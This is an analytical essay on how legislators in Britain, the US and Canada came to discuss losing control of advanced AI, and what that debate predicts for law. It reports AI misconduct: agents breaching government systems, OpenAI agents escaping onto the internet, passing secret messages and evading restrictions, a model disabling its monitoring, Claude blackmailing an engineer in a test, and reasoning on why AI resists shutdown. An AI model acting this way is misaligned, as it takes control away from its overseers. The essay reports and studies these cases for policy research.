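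Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to support the bill and to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, to pursue an international agreement. They came from parties including Labour, the Conservatives, the Liberal Democrats and the Scottish National Party. Fifteen were former ministers, and one, Robin Butler, had headed the civil service. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach.

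The letter is weak evidence that dozens of members began to worry only after the incidents. ControlAI published it, and 93 members at Westminster had already signed the group's earlier statement by May. Goldsmith and Foster, who both signed the letter, had spoken in Fairfax's debate in January. The letter does go further than the statement, backing a ban rather than binding regulation, so some members may have hardened their views.

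Lake then obtained a debate in the main Commons chamber, most likely on Thursday 19 November. Mansfield (2026), in *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*, reported on Monday 26 October that it would take place that evening. More than three weeks later, Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, reported that it would take place "later today (Thursday)", in time set aside for backbench business. The November date is more likely because Davies calls this debate the first, which would be odd if Lake had already led one in October. The Commons may have postponed the October debate, or Lake may have spoken on both days in different kinds of debate. Both articles appeared before the event they describe, so the date can only be confirmed in Hansard.

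Lake's plans reflected new arguments that had become available over the summer. In December 2025 he had relied on laboratory tests, including one in which an OpenAI model tried to disable the mechanisms monitoring it. Now he could cite AI agents that had breached government systems in Australia and the United States, and an engineer who had left Anthropic and warned that superintelligent AI could threaten human existence within the decade.

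### From a committee to the prime minister

The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee took up the subject in an inquiry chaired by Liam Byrne, a Labour MP. The committee had taken evidence on AI and the future of the workforce in April. On 16 September, Byrne wrote to Narayan about AI regulation and said he intended to hold a hearing on trust and AI security. Narayan (2026) replied a week later that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

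The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) lists the witnesses for the hearing on 13 October. The first hour went to independent researchers, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Steven Adler, who both used to work at OpenAI. Representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta came next, followed by officials and the director of AISI. Critics who had worked at a leading AI company could therefore put their case to MPs on the public record before the companies did, whereas industry had dominated ministers' private meetings.

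On 18 November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which identifies ten gaps in British law and policy, including no power to halt the deployment of a dangerous model, no compulsory incident reporting, and no controls on how companies train and use models internally before release. The committee's seven Labour, two Conservative and two Liberal Democrat members warned that the risks of "misuse, loss of control, cyber-attacks and other harms" could outpace people's ability to manage them.

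They reached this conclusion by arguing that AI will enrich Britain only if firms and the public adopt it, that people won't adopt what they don't trust, and that agents breaking out of test environments have damaged trust. So the focus on economic growth, which had kept loss of control out of so many debates, could also be a reason to raise it. But this argument makes safety valuable mainly for the sake of adoption, so it would be much less help to an MP who thought Britain should give up some growth to avoid a catastrophe.

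Byrne raised the subject with Burnham in person on 30 November, when the prime minister gave evidence to the Liaison Committee, which is made up of select committee chairs. Burnham spoke of a "dangerous tipping point" and wanted countries to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" (Self, 2026, *Burnham*). He also wrote to the committee about AI in a letter that his office published that evening (Burnham, 2026, *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI*).

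*Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) includes a transcript in which Burnham, the prime minister, quotes a letter he had received from AISI the day before. AISI staff told him that AI companies were now using AI to build their next models. They believed, though with great uncertainty, that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". Burnham then set out four principles: people must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene, developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts must be able to check developers' work, and AI should be a force for good.

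Byrne told Burnham that the principles echoed the committee's report. They clearly do on incident reporting and independent checks, though Byrne, as the committee's chair, had reason to look for similarities. Burnham called the principles the start of a conversation, and they were not yet proposals for a law.

In October Lord Nagaraju, a Labour peer, asked whether the House of Lords might try out a regular slot for questions on AI, given how fast AI was developing. According to Parallel Parliament, the committee responsible had no plans to do so because peers could already use the existing procedures.

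### What the order of events can show

Organised briefing explains the debates of December and January and NC12 better than the summer incidents do, since those incidents came later. Mohamed thanked two people from PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI, for helping him prepare. Fairfax acknowledged ControlAI's support with his speech. Baroness Ritchie said ControlAI's advisers had told her that no technical solution to controlling superintelligence was in sight. Several speakers also used the same material. Mohamed, Fairfax and Goldsmith all quoted the 2023 statement on extinction risk, and Ritchie referred to it.

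A member who thanks a campaign group may have been worried already. Fairfax certainly was, since he had spoken on the subject about a year before ControlAI had any contacts in Parliament. The campaigners seem to have given him better material and possibly a larger audience. Mohamed said that PauseAI had sent MPs a briefing before the December debate, yet 14 of the 16 speakers still talked mainly about something else.

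Campaigners against superintelligence briefed members, and so did the Institution of Engineering and Technology, a professional body. Before the January debate, it told peers that AI safety should also cover financial and reputational harm and mental health. The briefing shifted the debate back towards present harms. Baroness Browning quoted it, and Clement-Jones asked the government for the same broad definition.

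MI5's warning may have mattered as much as any campaign. Fairfax based his question on it, and Foster, Harding, Camrose and Leong all referred to it. Politicians who worry that the subject sounds like science fiction can more comfortably cite the head of the security service than a campaigner or an executive with a product to sell.

The case for a focusing event is strongest for the government. Narayan held the AI brief in both December 2025 and September 2026. He didn't mention loss of control in December, but in September he described several incidents of AI agents exceeding their instructions and gave them as a reason for his statement. Because he held the job both times, the change can't be explained by a more worried minister taking over.

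Other explanations are possible. Burnham had become prime minister in the meantime, and by July his government was breaking up the science department, according to *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* (Saran, 2026). Narayan now made his statements from the Cabinet Office and was working closely with the security minister. A minister in that position might have said more about dangerous AI agents and less about growth even if there had been no incidents that summer. The incidents are still the more natural explanation, because his statement is mostly about them.

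The incidents didn't change everything that Parliament produced that autumn. On 14 September, a week after the statement, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), which concentrates on discrimination, privacy and access to redress. The committee had presumably taken most of its evidence before the summer, so the report isn't a fair test of how seriously its members took the incidents. It does show that a sudden event has little immediate effect on an inquiry that is nearly finished.

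Warnings from insiders are the hardest cause to separate from the others. Company heads had been warning of extinction since 2023, but few British legislators had repeated it, so such warnings were not enough alone. In September 2026 they coincided with other possible causes. The letter to Burnham, published by a campaign group, came four days after the ministerial statement, three days after Sobel's bill, and after expert warnings, one of them from an Anthropic employee, that superintelligent AI had a more than 10 per cent chance of wiping out humanity (BriefTea's *UK lawmakers urge Andy Burnham to ban superintelligent AI*, a summary of a Guardian report). Nobody can tell from the dates which of these persuaded a particular MP to sign.

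Burnham said he had been persuaded by AISI, conversations with other leaders, and direct talks with the AI companies, some of which were becoming worried about the pace. He also told the committee that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. His testimony is useful, but a prime minister would probably rather credit scientists and company heads than a campaign group that had been writing to his MPs for two years.

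A better test would need a parliament whose members read the same news about the summer incidents but had heard little from campaigners. If they also began to discuss loss of control in autumn 2026, the incidents probably mattered more than the briefings.

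## How loss of control entered debate in the US Congress and the Canadian Parliament

Neither the US Congress nor the Canadian Parliament provides that test, because campaigners had reached both well before the summer of 2026. By March that year, ControlAI had briefed more than 90 congressional offices, according to its chief executive (Andrea, 2026). But senators had discussed losing control of AI at a hearing in July 2023, more than a year before ControlAI began approaching British politicians, so its briefings can't explain how the subject first came up in Congress.

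### An early start in the Senate

On 25 July 2023, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee heard from Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Dario Amodei. Before they testified, the chair, Richard Blumenthal, said the public was gripped by the image of a machine "out of control, autonomous, self-replicating", and that the witnesses had described dangers including human extinction. He wanted a new agency to develop countermeasures, for example against an AI system "in effect programmed to resist any turning off".

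Those were a legislator's own words, though Blumenthal said the written testimony had reinforced his fears. The witnesses were more specific. Bengio thought regulation and liability might cut the chance of a rogue AI by a factor of 100, but not to zero. Russell proposed a mandatory kill switch for systems that break into other computers or copy themselves. His proposal would have covered what OpenAI's agents did three years later. Amodei left fully autonomous AI to his written testimony and spent his opening statement mainly on biological weapons.

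The discussion soon moved to more familiar topics. Josh Hawley, the senior Republican, listed his priorities as workers, children, consumers and national security, and a long exchange covered where computer chips are made and what would happen if China invaded Taiwan.

Chuck Schumer's AI Insight Forums, a series of briefings for senators that began that autumn, left much less on the record because they were held behind closed doors. Christina Montgomery, an IBM executive, told one briefing that AI was not an existential risk and that the country didn't need to license it. Her remarks became public because a colleague of hers recounted them to reporters, according to Roll Call. There is no public record of what senators replied.

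Schumer's road map of May 2024 mentioned existential risk only once, but a few members were working on related dangers. In April 2024, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King had proposed federal oversight of the largest models to guard against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats, which are mostly forms of misuse. In the House, Ted Lieu and Sara Jacobs got a provision into a draft defence bill that required a human to take part in any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. Lieu, who had signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, told Roll Call that he and his colleagues were "still gathering data" on other dangers, such as AI that explains how to build a better biological weapon. Romney doubted that his own proposal would pass that year, because Congress moves "as slow as molasses". Both men made these remarks in interviews, so the remarks are not in the debate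 record.

This small group's silence is therefore hard to attribute to ignorance, since Blumenthal's subcommittee had heard the case from some of the best-qualified people in the world. Its members lacked an occasion that drew in colleagues who had not already chosen to work on AI.

### A hearing about China

Loss of control came up in Congress in June 2025, at a hearing of the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. Most of the hearing, titled "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead", was about US leadership in AI, but members of both parties also asked about AI that its makers can't control. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* quotes the main exchanges, and *Congress Asks Better Questions*, by the blogger thezvi, goes through the video member by member.

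Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, opened with a film clip of what he called a "rogue AI army" and announced a bill requiring artificial general intelligence to be aligned with human values. Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked about an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude tried to blackmail an engineer. Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy and one of the three witnesses, tried to reassure Dunn that safety testing might reduce such risks. "I'm not sure I feel a lot better," Dunn replied. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, asked what would happen once AI systems did their own research and development.

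The rivalry with China made it easier to ask about loss of control. A member who worries about an American company losing control of its AI may sound hostile to American industry, but nobody on this committee would object to the same worry about a Chinese company. Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, first asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their advanced systems. She then broadened the question, asking whether "loss of control by any nation-state, including our own" could produce an independent AI that every country would have to deal with.

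The choice of witnesses also helped. Mark Beall, who distinguished the commercial race from the race towards superintelligence, was a former Pentagon official. He also wanted to protect American technology and sell it abroad, so he could raise loss of control with a committee of China hawks without seeming soft on China. Seth Moulton, a Democrat, asked him what to put in an international agreement like the Geneva Conventions that might limit what adversaries do with AI "at the extremes".

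When Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, asked whether safety slowed companies down, Clark compared it to airbags and seat belts, which made people more willing to buy cars. Johnson then asked the third witness, Thomas Mahnken, the same question, and Mahnken thought that too much emphasis on safety could slow the country down. Johnson said that the testimony had "scared the hell out of many of these committee members".

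Tokuda asked her question after two others on unrelated subjects and left no time for an answer. Rivalry also limited the discussion. Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, treated superintelligence as a prize that would make its first owner the superpower of the century. Ashley Hinson, an Iowa Republican, asked Clark how Anthropic managed possible conflicts of interest, given that some of its staff had worked in the Biden administration or at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research. Her question is one of the few in these proceedings that comes close to an anti-expert appeal.

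Thezvi quotes a commentator who called the House hearing the most serious discussion of artificial general intelligence in the history of Congress. The Senate hearing of 2023 probably went deeper, since two of its three witnesses had spent years on the problem of control. The House hearing was more important because it showed how widely the concern had spread. At least four members, two from each party, raised the risk of AI escaping or defying its makers, and they weren't on a technology committee.

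### What Congress put on record in 2026

Members of Congress spoke about losing control of AI more often in 2026, but much of it happened outside the debate record.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Whose words | Where they appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 February | Bernie Sanders speaks in the Senate | A legislator's | Congressional Record |
| 16 April | House subcommittee roundtable | Legislators' and panellists' | News reports; a roundtable is less formal than a hearing and may have no official transcript |
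| May | 35 members sign a letter on AI | Legislators' | Outside the record, unless a member has it printed there |
| 3 September | Sanders and Greg Casar announce a bill | Legislators' | Press release |
| 8–9 September | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic; Sanders and Casar respond | A researcher's, then legislators' | Social media and the press |
| Early December | Sanders speaks in the Senate again | A legislator's | Congressional Record |

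Sanders told the Senate in February that "human beings could actually lose control over the planet". He said Geoffrey Hinton had told him there was a real chance of this, and that researchers in California had compared AI companies to people building a plane while flying it. He added that AI "already does weird stuff" and can lie, cheat and "even blackmail".

These passages make up only about a sixth of the speech in the Congressional Record. Much more of it concerns jobs, including those of truck drivers, accountants and fast-food workers, and the rest covers billionaires, children's friendships with chatbots, and the electricity that data centres use. Under the coding rule applied above to the Westminster Hall debate, the speech's main frame would be work. Sanders proposed a moratorium on new data centres for all these reasons. This breadth probably made it easier for him to raise extinction,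 because he has talked about inequality for decades and could add the risk to a speech about billionaires without seeming to change the subject.

Sanders also said that Congress was "way, way behind where it should be" in understanding AI. He was arguing for urgency, so he may have exaggerated, but a month earlier an amateur survey had found few members who took very advanced AI seriously.

Members' worries differed widely at the April roundtable held by a subcommittee of the House Oversight Committee. According to the news story on Rep. Dave Min's website, members asked about chatbots handling government data, AI-generated pornography and the use of AI in the war with Iran. John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, did worry about AI disobeying people, but he feared that it might stop American forces from using lethal force because it judged the action immoral.

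Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked the most direct question, which was whether anyone on the panel believed that, in the AI race, "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, answered, "I don't think it's going to kill us," but urged the government to seriously fund AI safety research. Beall, also on the panel, warned that the country could lose its lead if Congress ignored AI's risks to national security.

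Anthropic had recently alarmed several members by announcing that its model Mythos was so good at getting past computer security that only selected customers could use it. The company was warning about its own product, and most of the danger was hypothetical until the summer.

### The superintelligence bill and the resignation

On 3 September, Sanders and Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The press release from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, describes a permanent ban on developing or deploying AI that surpasses human intelligence or could overthrow governments. The ban would also cover systems with specific dangerous abilities, such as subverting a shutdown command. Work on other advanced AI would pause until a new federal regulator had written safety rules and set up a process for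 reviewing models.

The regulator would be a cabinet-level agency with an advisory board of AI experts. It would monitor the most capable systems throughout their development and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, which the release compares to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. The United States would also have to seek international agreements and use tools such as export controls to stop superintelligence elsewhere.

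At least on paper, the last part answers the objection that China would go ahead anyway. The ban on systems that resist shutdown is also easier to apply than the ban on systems smarter than people, because regulators can test whether a model shuts down on command but would struggle to agree on when it has surpassed human intelligence.

Sanders and Casar justified the bill mainly by the summer's incidents. They said that more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI had got onto the internet on their own, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to get around the company's restrictions, and that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. They also quoted earlier promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause if their models became too dangerous. In February, Sanders had relied on what experts told him and on models' odd behaviour. By September, he could cite real systems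 and the companies' own admissions, and he had moved from proposing a halt on data centres to proposing a ban on a kind of AI.

According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, Sanders is the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban, and his position doesn't fit neatly on the left–right spectrum. Steve Bannon, the right-wing broadcaster and former Trump adviser, had already joined him in opposing data centres.

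Five days after the announcement, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Two Anthropic employees publicly supported the warning. According to Common Dreams, one of them, Samuel Marks, said that developers who feared extinction kept going partly for commercial reasons and partly because they thought less responsible rivals would do worse.

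Sanders and Casar announced their bill before the resignation, so the resignation can't have caused it. But it gave them a new argument for the bill, and Casar called on Congress to hold hearings. Paul Williams, who runs a policy think tank, pointed out that the Senate committee responsible for technology had no AI hearings scheduled for four months and was giving priority to a bill on college sports. One journalist complained that there had been "almost zero hearings" on how AI threatens security, privacy and employment. That was an exaggeration, since many witnesses testified to Congress about AI in 2025.

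In the Senate in early December, Sanders called AI a "national emergency" and again urged a pause and a ban, according to Newsweek's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (2026).

### How superintelligence reached a privacy committee in Ottawa

In Canada, loss of control entered the official record through the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics. On 17 September 2025 the committee adopted a motion by Luc Thériault, of the Quebec nationalist party Bloc Québécois, to study AI and how to regulate it. In the transcript for 26 November, *Evidence, Number 019* (2025), Thériault tells colleagues he proposed the study after reading the "Statement on Superintelligence" and says of it, "It blew me away."

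He had probably confused two documents. The words he paraphrased, about pandemics and nuclear war, come from the *Statement on AI Risk* of May 2023. The actual *Statement on Superintelligence* came out in October 2025, after the committee had adopted his motion. If he meant the earlier statement, a member of a committee responsible for ethics took more than two years to take notice of the best-known warning about AI, which is good evidence that ignorance was part of the problem in Canada.

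Andrea says that ControlAI's work led to the hearings. Both accounts could be true, if campaigners drew Thériault's attention to the statement, though ControlAI has an obvious reason to claim the credit. Three of the twelve witnesses listed here (Leahy, Alfour and Miotti) had ties to it:

| Date | Witnesses | Who they were |
|---|---|---|
| 26 November 2025 | Malo Bourgon; Antoine Guilmain | Head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned of extinction; a privacy lawyer |
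| 1 December 2025 | Connor Leahy; Gabriel Alfour | Heads of Conjecture, an AI safety company; Leahy advised ControlAI and Alfour helped found it |
| 26 January 2026 | Wyatt Tessari L'Allié; Etienne Brisson; Steven Adler; Andrea Miotti | Founder of AI Governance and Safety Canada; the Human Line Project, which supports people harmed by chatbots; a former OpenAI researcher; head of ControlAI |
| 2 February 2026 | David Krueger; Anthony Aguirre; Max Tegmark | A machine learning professor in Montreal; leaders of the Future of Life Institute |
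| 5 February 2026 | Evan Solomon | Canada's AI minister |

Bourgon gave members the fullest explanation of why a machine might resist being switched off. A system with almost any goal will do worse at that goal if someone turns it off, gives it fewer resources or changes its objective, so a sufficiently capable one has a reason to prevent all three, even without a human wish to survive. Bourgon said that such resistance had been theoretical ten years earlier, but that crude versions were now appearing in tests.

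Guilmain, who was sceptical, admitted that he could not define superintelligence and asked whether Parliament should impose a moratorium on something nobody can define. He preferred to enforce existing laws properly. To illustrate the burden of new ones, he described a gym owner in Saint-Louis-du-Ha! Ha!, Quebec, who wants to use AI to analyse customers' movements. The example is a fair criticism of broad AI laws, but it hardly applies to Bourgon's proposal, which would restrict only the race to build AI that exceeds people at everything.

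### What Canadian members asked

Members were more curious than convinced. At the first hearing, the Conservative Michael Barrett asked Bourgon whether preventing the worst case required a moratorium. His colleague Michael Cooper asked about the cost of European rules and said Canada was lagging in adopting AI. Abdelhaq Sari, a Liberal who said he had used AI for more than 30 years, wondered whether governments should regulate how people use a technology rather than how companies develop it. That approach would do little about a system that escapes before it is deployed.

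Gabriel Hardy, another Conservative, divided people into "doomers", realists and enthusiasts, and said scientists had once predicted that anyone travelling by car at 100 kilometres an hour would die. He asked what was different this time. Bourgon conceded that many past warnings about technology had been wrong, but said those about nuclear weapons had been right.

Five days later, according to *Evidence, Number 020* (2025), Hardy asked whether Canada would fall behind if it stopped research on superintelligence and others carried on. Alfour, who had 20 seconds to reply, said that stopping would not hurt Canada, because any country that built a superintelligence would endanger its own security. Linda Lapointe, a Liberal, told the witnesses that she found their comments "very disturbing" and asked what Canada's new AI safety institute should measure.

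At the February hearing, recorded in *Evidence of meeting #25*, Lapointe noted that the committee had heard from only one woman and asked whether women researchers saw the danger differently. Barrett asked how a government could redirect an industry that was making products people would pay for. Aguirre pointed to the pharmaceutical industry, where companies also seek profit but must prove that a product is safe before selling it.

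Most of the explicit warnings in these transcripts therefore came from witnesses. Thériault is the main exception. *Evidence of meeting #26* records that on 5 February he compared the situation to Russian roulette, told Solomon that the only disagreement was about how many bullets were in the gun, and asked whether the minister favoured a pause. Solomon had already said that a prominent Canadian researcher, Rich Sutton, disagreed with Hinton and Bengio, and that the government's job was to be neither cheerleader nor doomsayer. When the chair asked for something close to a one-word answer on the pause, Solomon talked about $50 million for the safety institute. Hardy spoke next, said he was "completely changing the subject", and asked about electricity for data centres.

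A Senate committee also heard from a witness in April 2026 who urged it to support a ban on superintelligence, to prevent the erosion of democracy as well as human extinction, according to The Wire Report's *Feds must ban development of superintelligence to prevent democratic erosion* (2026). On 16 June, the House industry committee finished a separate AI study whose topics included defence, autonomous weapons and public trust (Giuliani, 2026).

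It is unclear how much of this reached the floor of either Canadian chamber. Neither seems to have held a dedicated debate like those in Britain, though a single question or short statement would be easy to miss. Support was stronger outside the record. Two senators and several MPs have signed ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, which calls for an international ban on superintelligence, and one of the MPs signed on behalf of all the Bloc's MPs. No British party had gone that far as a group. A researcher who relied on plenary transcripts might still conclude that the Bloc had little interest in the subject.

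### Witnesses, champions, incidents and resignations

Expert witnesses gave the longest and clearest discussions of loss of control in both countries, but the witnesses came from a small circle. Beall appeared before US House members in 2025 and again in 2026. Adler gave evidence in Ottawa in January and to British MPs in October. Similar warnings in the three legislatures were therefore not independent of one another. Witnesses also need an invitation, so someone in the legislature must already want to hear from them.

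Individual champions are therefore more important than the length of their speeches suggests. Blumenthal chaired the 2023 hearing and Thériault proposed the Canadian study, and both then repeated the experts' warnings as their own. Sanders did not need a committee because the Senate's rules let him speak at length. But a subject that depends on one member can easily drop out of debate, as it did when Hardy changed the subject.

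Incidents seem to have affected what legislators already concerned about loss of control asked for more than whether they spoke. Sanders was already warning about it in February, and the summer's events helped him turn the warning into a call for a specific ban. Incidents may also have persuaded members who had never raised the subject to do so, but the American and Canadian evidence is too thin to tell.

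Canada allows a rough comparison between the response to a resignation and the response to an incident with victims. The day after Coxon resigned, Solomon said solutions existed, according to The Canadian Press' *AI minister says solutions exist after Anthropic researcher quits over safety fears* (2026). A week later, someone at a Montreal conference asked him whether AI posed an existential risk. He said, "We take all the risks seriously," and announced up to $300 million from Canada and Germany for Bengio's research on safe AI, as The Canadian Press' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026) reports. Prime Minister Mark Carney proposed an international board for "technology stability" in an interview that week. Both men responded substantially, but outside Parliament.

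Then, at the end of September, news reports suggested that ChatGPT had coached the person who carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Carney said that Parliament would address AI safety that autumn (Karadeglija, 2026, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*). It wasn't clear whether he meant a new law or a digital safety bill his government had already proposed. His promise came within days of the reports, whereas a researcher's warning about human extinction had not led to one. "AI safety" here meant protecting people from what a chatbot tells its users, which is a different problem from losing control of one.

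By December, Canadian MPs had so many AI studies under way that members of several parties were interested in creating a permanent House committee on AI (Legree, 2026, *MPs consider creating House committee on AI as tech dominates Parliament’s agenda*). Such a committee would give someone like Thériault far more than five minutes with a minister. But it could just as easily spend its time on chatbots and data centres as on loss of control, depending on who chairs it and who is invited to testify.

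## What debate predicts for legislation

By early December 2026, members of the British Parliament and the US Congress had been discussing loss of control regularly for about a year, but neither legislature had passed a law on it. The European Union had a law that covers it, although members of the European Parliament had said little about the risk before they voted. So far, debate looks like a poor guide to legislation. But a year is a short time in lawmaking, and some kinds of speech are probably better predictors than others.

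### Attention moves faster than law

Congress can change what it talks about far more easily than what it enacts. In *Representation and Agenda Setting* (2004), the political scientists Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner compared the problems Americans thought most important with the subjects of congressional hearings and laws. Hearings matched the public's priorities closely over time, and laws did so less closely. A committee chair can call a hearing almost alone, while a law needs a majority in both chambers, time on the floor and usually the president's signature.

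Debate can also be correlated with legislation without causing it. A government bill goes through several debates before it becomes law, so a researcher who counts every speech on a subject will find a burst of them just before each statute. It is more useful to count only the speeches members made before the bill was introduced. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and much of the European Parliament's debate about AI came afterwards, so the influence probably ran mainly from the bill to the debate.

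### A test on Twitter

Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, tested whether the American public could influence Congress's attention to AI. The study classified tweets and newspaper articles from 2017 to 2019 by three frames, and a message could contain more than one. The innovation frame is about growth, the competition frame is mostly about China, and the ethics frame covers bias, rights, accountability and safety.

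| Source | Messages about AI | Ethics | Innovation | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public tweets | 4,895,518 | 5% | 19% | 4% |
| Tweets from Congress | 1,477 | 28% | 28% | 13% |
| *New York Times* articles | 5,773 | 68% | 90% | 69% |

An article has room for all three frames, which probably explains the newspaper's high percentages. The gap between the public and Congress is more surprising. Members of Congress brought up ethics about as often as innovation, and proportionally more than five times as often as the public did.

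Schiff then used time-series models to see who followed whom. In its simplest form, such a model predicts Congress's attention in one period (*C*) from earlier attention by Congress itself, the public (*P*) and the news media (*N*):

*C*ₜ = *a* + Σ *b*ₖ*C*ₜ₋ₖ + Σ *d*ₖ*P*ₜ₋ₖ + Σ *m*ₖ*N*ₜ₋ₖ + *e*ₜ

Here *k* is the number of periods back and *e* is the prediction error. If the *d* terms improve the prediction, the public led Congress, at least in timing.

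The public led Congress on AI in general, and this was the clearest case of one of the three groups leading another. Congress also followed the public when people discussed AI as an economic matter, but not when they discussed ethics. Earlier work by Gilardi and colleagues, which Schiff cites, similarly found that moral frames were less likely than concrete ones to predict that a policy would be adopted.

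Warnings about catastrophe would mostly fall under ethics in this scheme, so the result is discouraging for anyone who expects public worry about extinction to reach Congress unaided. The result is also rather fragile. The 1,477 tweets average fewer than three per member over three years, and only 413 were about ethics, so a real effect could easily go undetected. Schiff warns that the method can show that attention moves together but gives only limited evidence of cause, and notes that an "AI safety" frame has since become more popular. The study also measured tweets rather than bills, and nobody seems to have repeated the test with legislation as the outcome.

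Voters' concerns have changed as well. In September 2026 Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, said AI was consistently one of the top issues voters raised with him (LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*).

### Where debate and law have gone together, and where they haven't

The table sorts legislatures by how much their members discussed loss of control and whether a law covers it. "Covers" is meant loosely, because, as Breese points out, no country had a law specifically on superintelligence in October 2026.

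| | No law covers loss of control | A law covers it, at least indirectly |
|---|---|---|
| **Much debate** | Britain and the US Congress, 2026 | No national case; California comes closest |
| **Little debate** | Britain and the US Congress, 2023–2024; Switzerland, to 2024 | EU AI Act, 2024; probably South Korea's AI Basic Act, 2024 |

The table has too few cases to establish a general rule, but it shows that a legislature can pass a law on the subject without much debate. Britain and the United States are the most informative cases because each appears twice. Between 2024 and 2026, both went from having little debate to having a good deal, but the legal position on loss of control did not change.

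California is only a state, and nobody seems to have counted speeches in its legislature, but its politicians argued at length over a 2024 bill on catastrophic risk. Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill and signed a milder one, SB 53, a year later. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, which it defines to include a model evading its developer's control. In 2026 Newsom signed two more laws, one on independent assessment of frontier models and one on a register of AI auditors. LaCasse notes that neither contains the vetoed bill's "kill switch" requirement.

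### What the EU and Korean laws say

The EU's AI Act deals with loss of control indirectly. Recital 110, part of the preamble, says international approaches have identified a need to watch for "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". It also mentions models that copy themselves or train other models. A recital only explains a law and creates no duties of its own.

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, and it is presumed to have them if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. Article 55 requires the developer to test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft or tampering. Neither article mentions loss of control. Recital 110 includes it among the systemic risks, and the *General-Purpose AI Code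 of Practice* (2025), a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, names it as one of four risks to assess.

The phrase about unintended issues of control appears word for word in the Bletchley Park declaration of November 2023. About five weeks after the declaration, EU negotiators agreed the outline of the Act in closed talks between the Parliament, the national governments and the Commission. The Commission's original proposal had no category for systemic risk from general-purpose models. The wording therefore most likely came from the summit and entered the law through the closed talks, and a researcher who read only plenary debates would not have predicted it.

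The Act may also have given national parliaments in the EU a reason to stay quiet. A Swedish or German member who worried about frontier models after 2021 could reasonably think the decision belonged to Brussels. Af Malmborg found roughly this in Sweden, where politicians left AI to the market and EU rules.

South Korea's AI Basic Act is a less certain case. The National Assembly passed it on 26 December 2024, and it took effect in January 2026. Developers of systems trained with more computing power than a threshold set by decree must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout each system's life and be ready to respond to safety incidents. Such thresholds are typical of laws written with frontier AI in mind. But the Act refers to safety in general, and much of it is about promoting the industry.

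It is also unclear how much Korean members said about loss of control before they voted. A reasonable guess is that they said little, because the vote came just over three weeks after the president had declared martial law, when the Assembly had more urgent matters to discuss. Confirming this would require reading the Korean transcripts.

### Why a bill can be popular and go nowhere

Britain's backbenchers can introduce bills fairly easily but can rarely get them passed. According to the Institute for Government's *Private members' bills*, MPs and peers who were not ministers introduced 2,516 bills between 2010 and 2024, and 110 of them became law. Three-quarters of those came from MPs who had won a place in the annual lottery for debating time. Only five of the 110 were Ten Minute Rule bills, the kind that Alex Sobel used to propose a ban on superintelligence.

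UK Parliament's *Private Members' Bill (under the Ten Minute Rule)* describes these bills as often a chance to voice an opinion "rather than a serious attempt to get a bill passed". It lists 1,057 of them, and fewer than one in a hundred appears to become law, though the figures for bills listed and bills passed may not cover exactly the same years.

The main obstacle to a private member's bill is time. The Commons usually considers these bills on only 13 Fridays in a session, and speeches have no time limit, so one opponent can talk until the day ends. Supporters can force a decision if 100 MPs vote for one, which is hard on a Friday, when most MPs are in their constituencies. A bill that needs new public spending, as one setting up an AI regulator probably would, also needs a motion that only the government can propose.

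*70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) gave 13 November as the date for the second reading of Sobel's bill, the bill's first full debate. The bill had little chance of getting further, even if MPs reached it that day, because the government opposed it.

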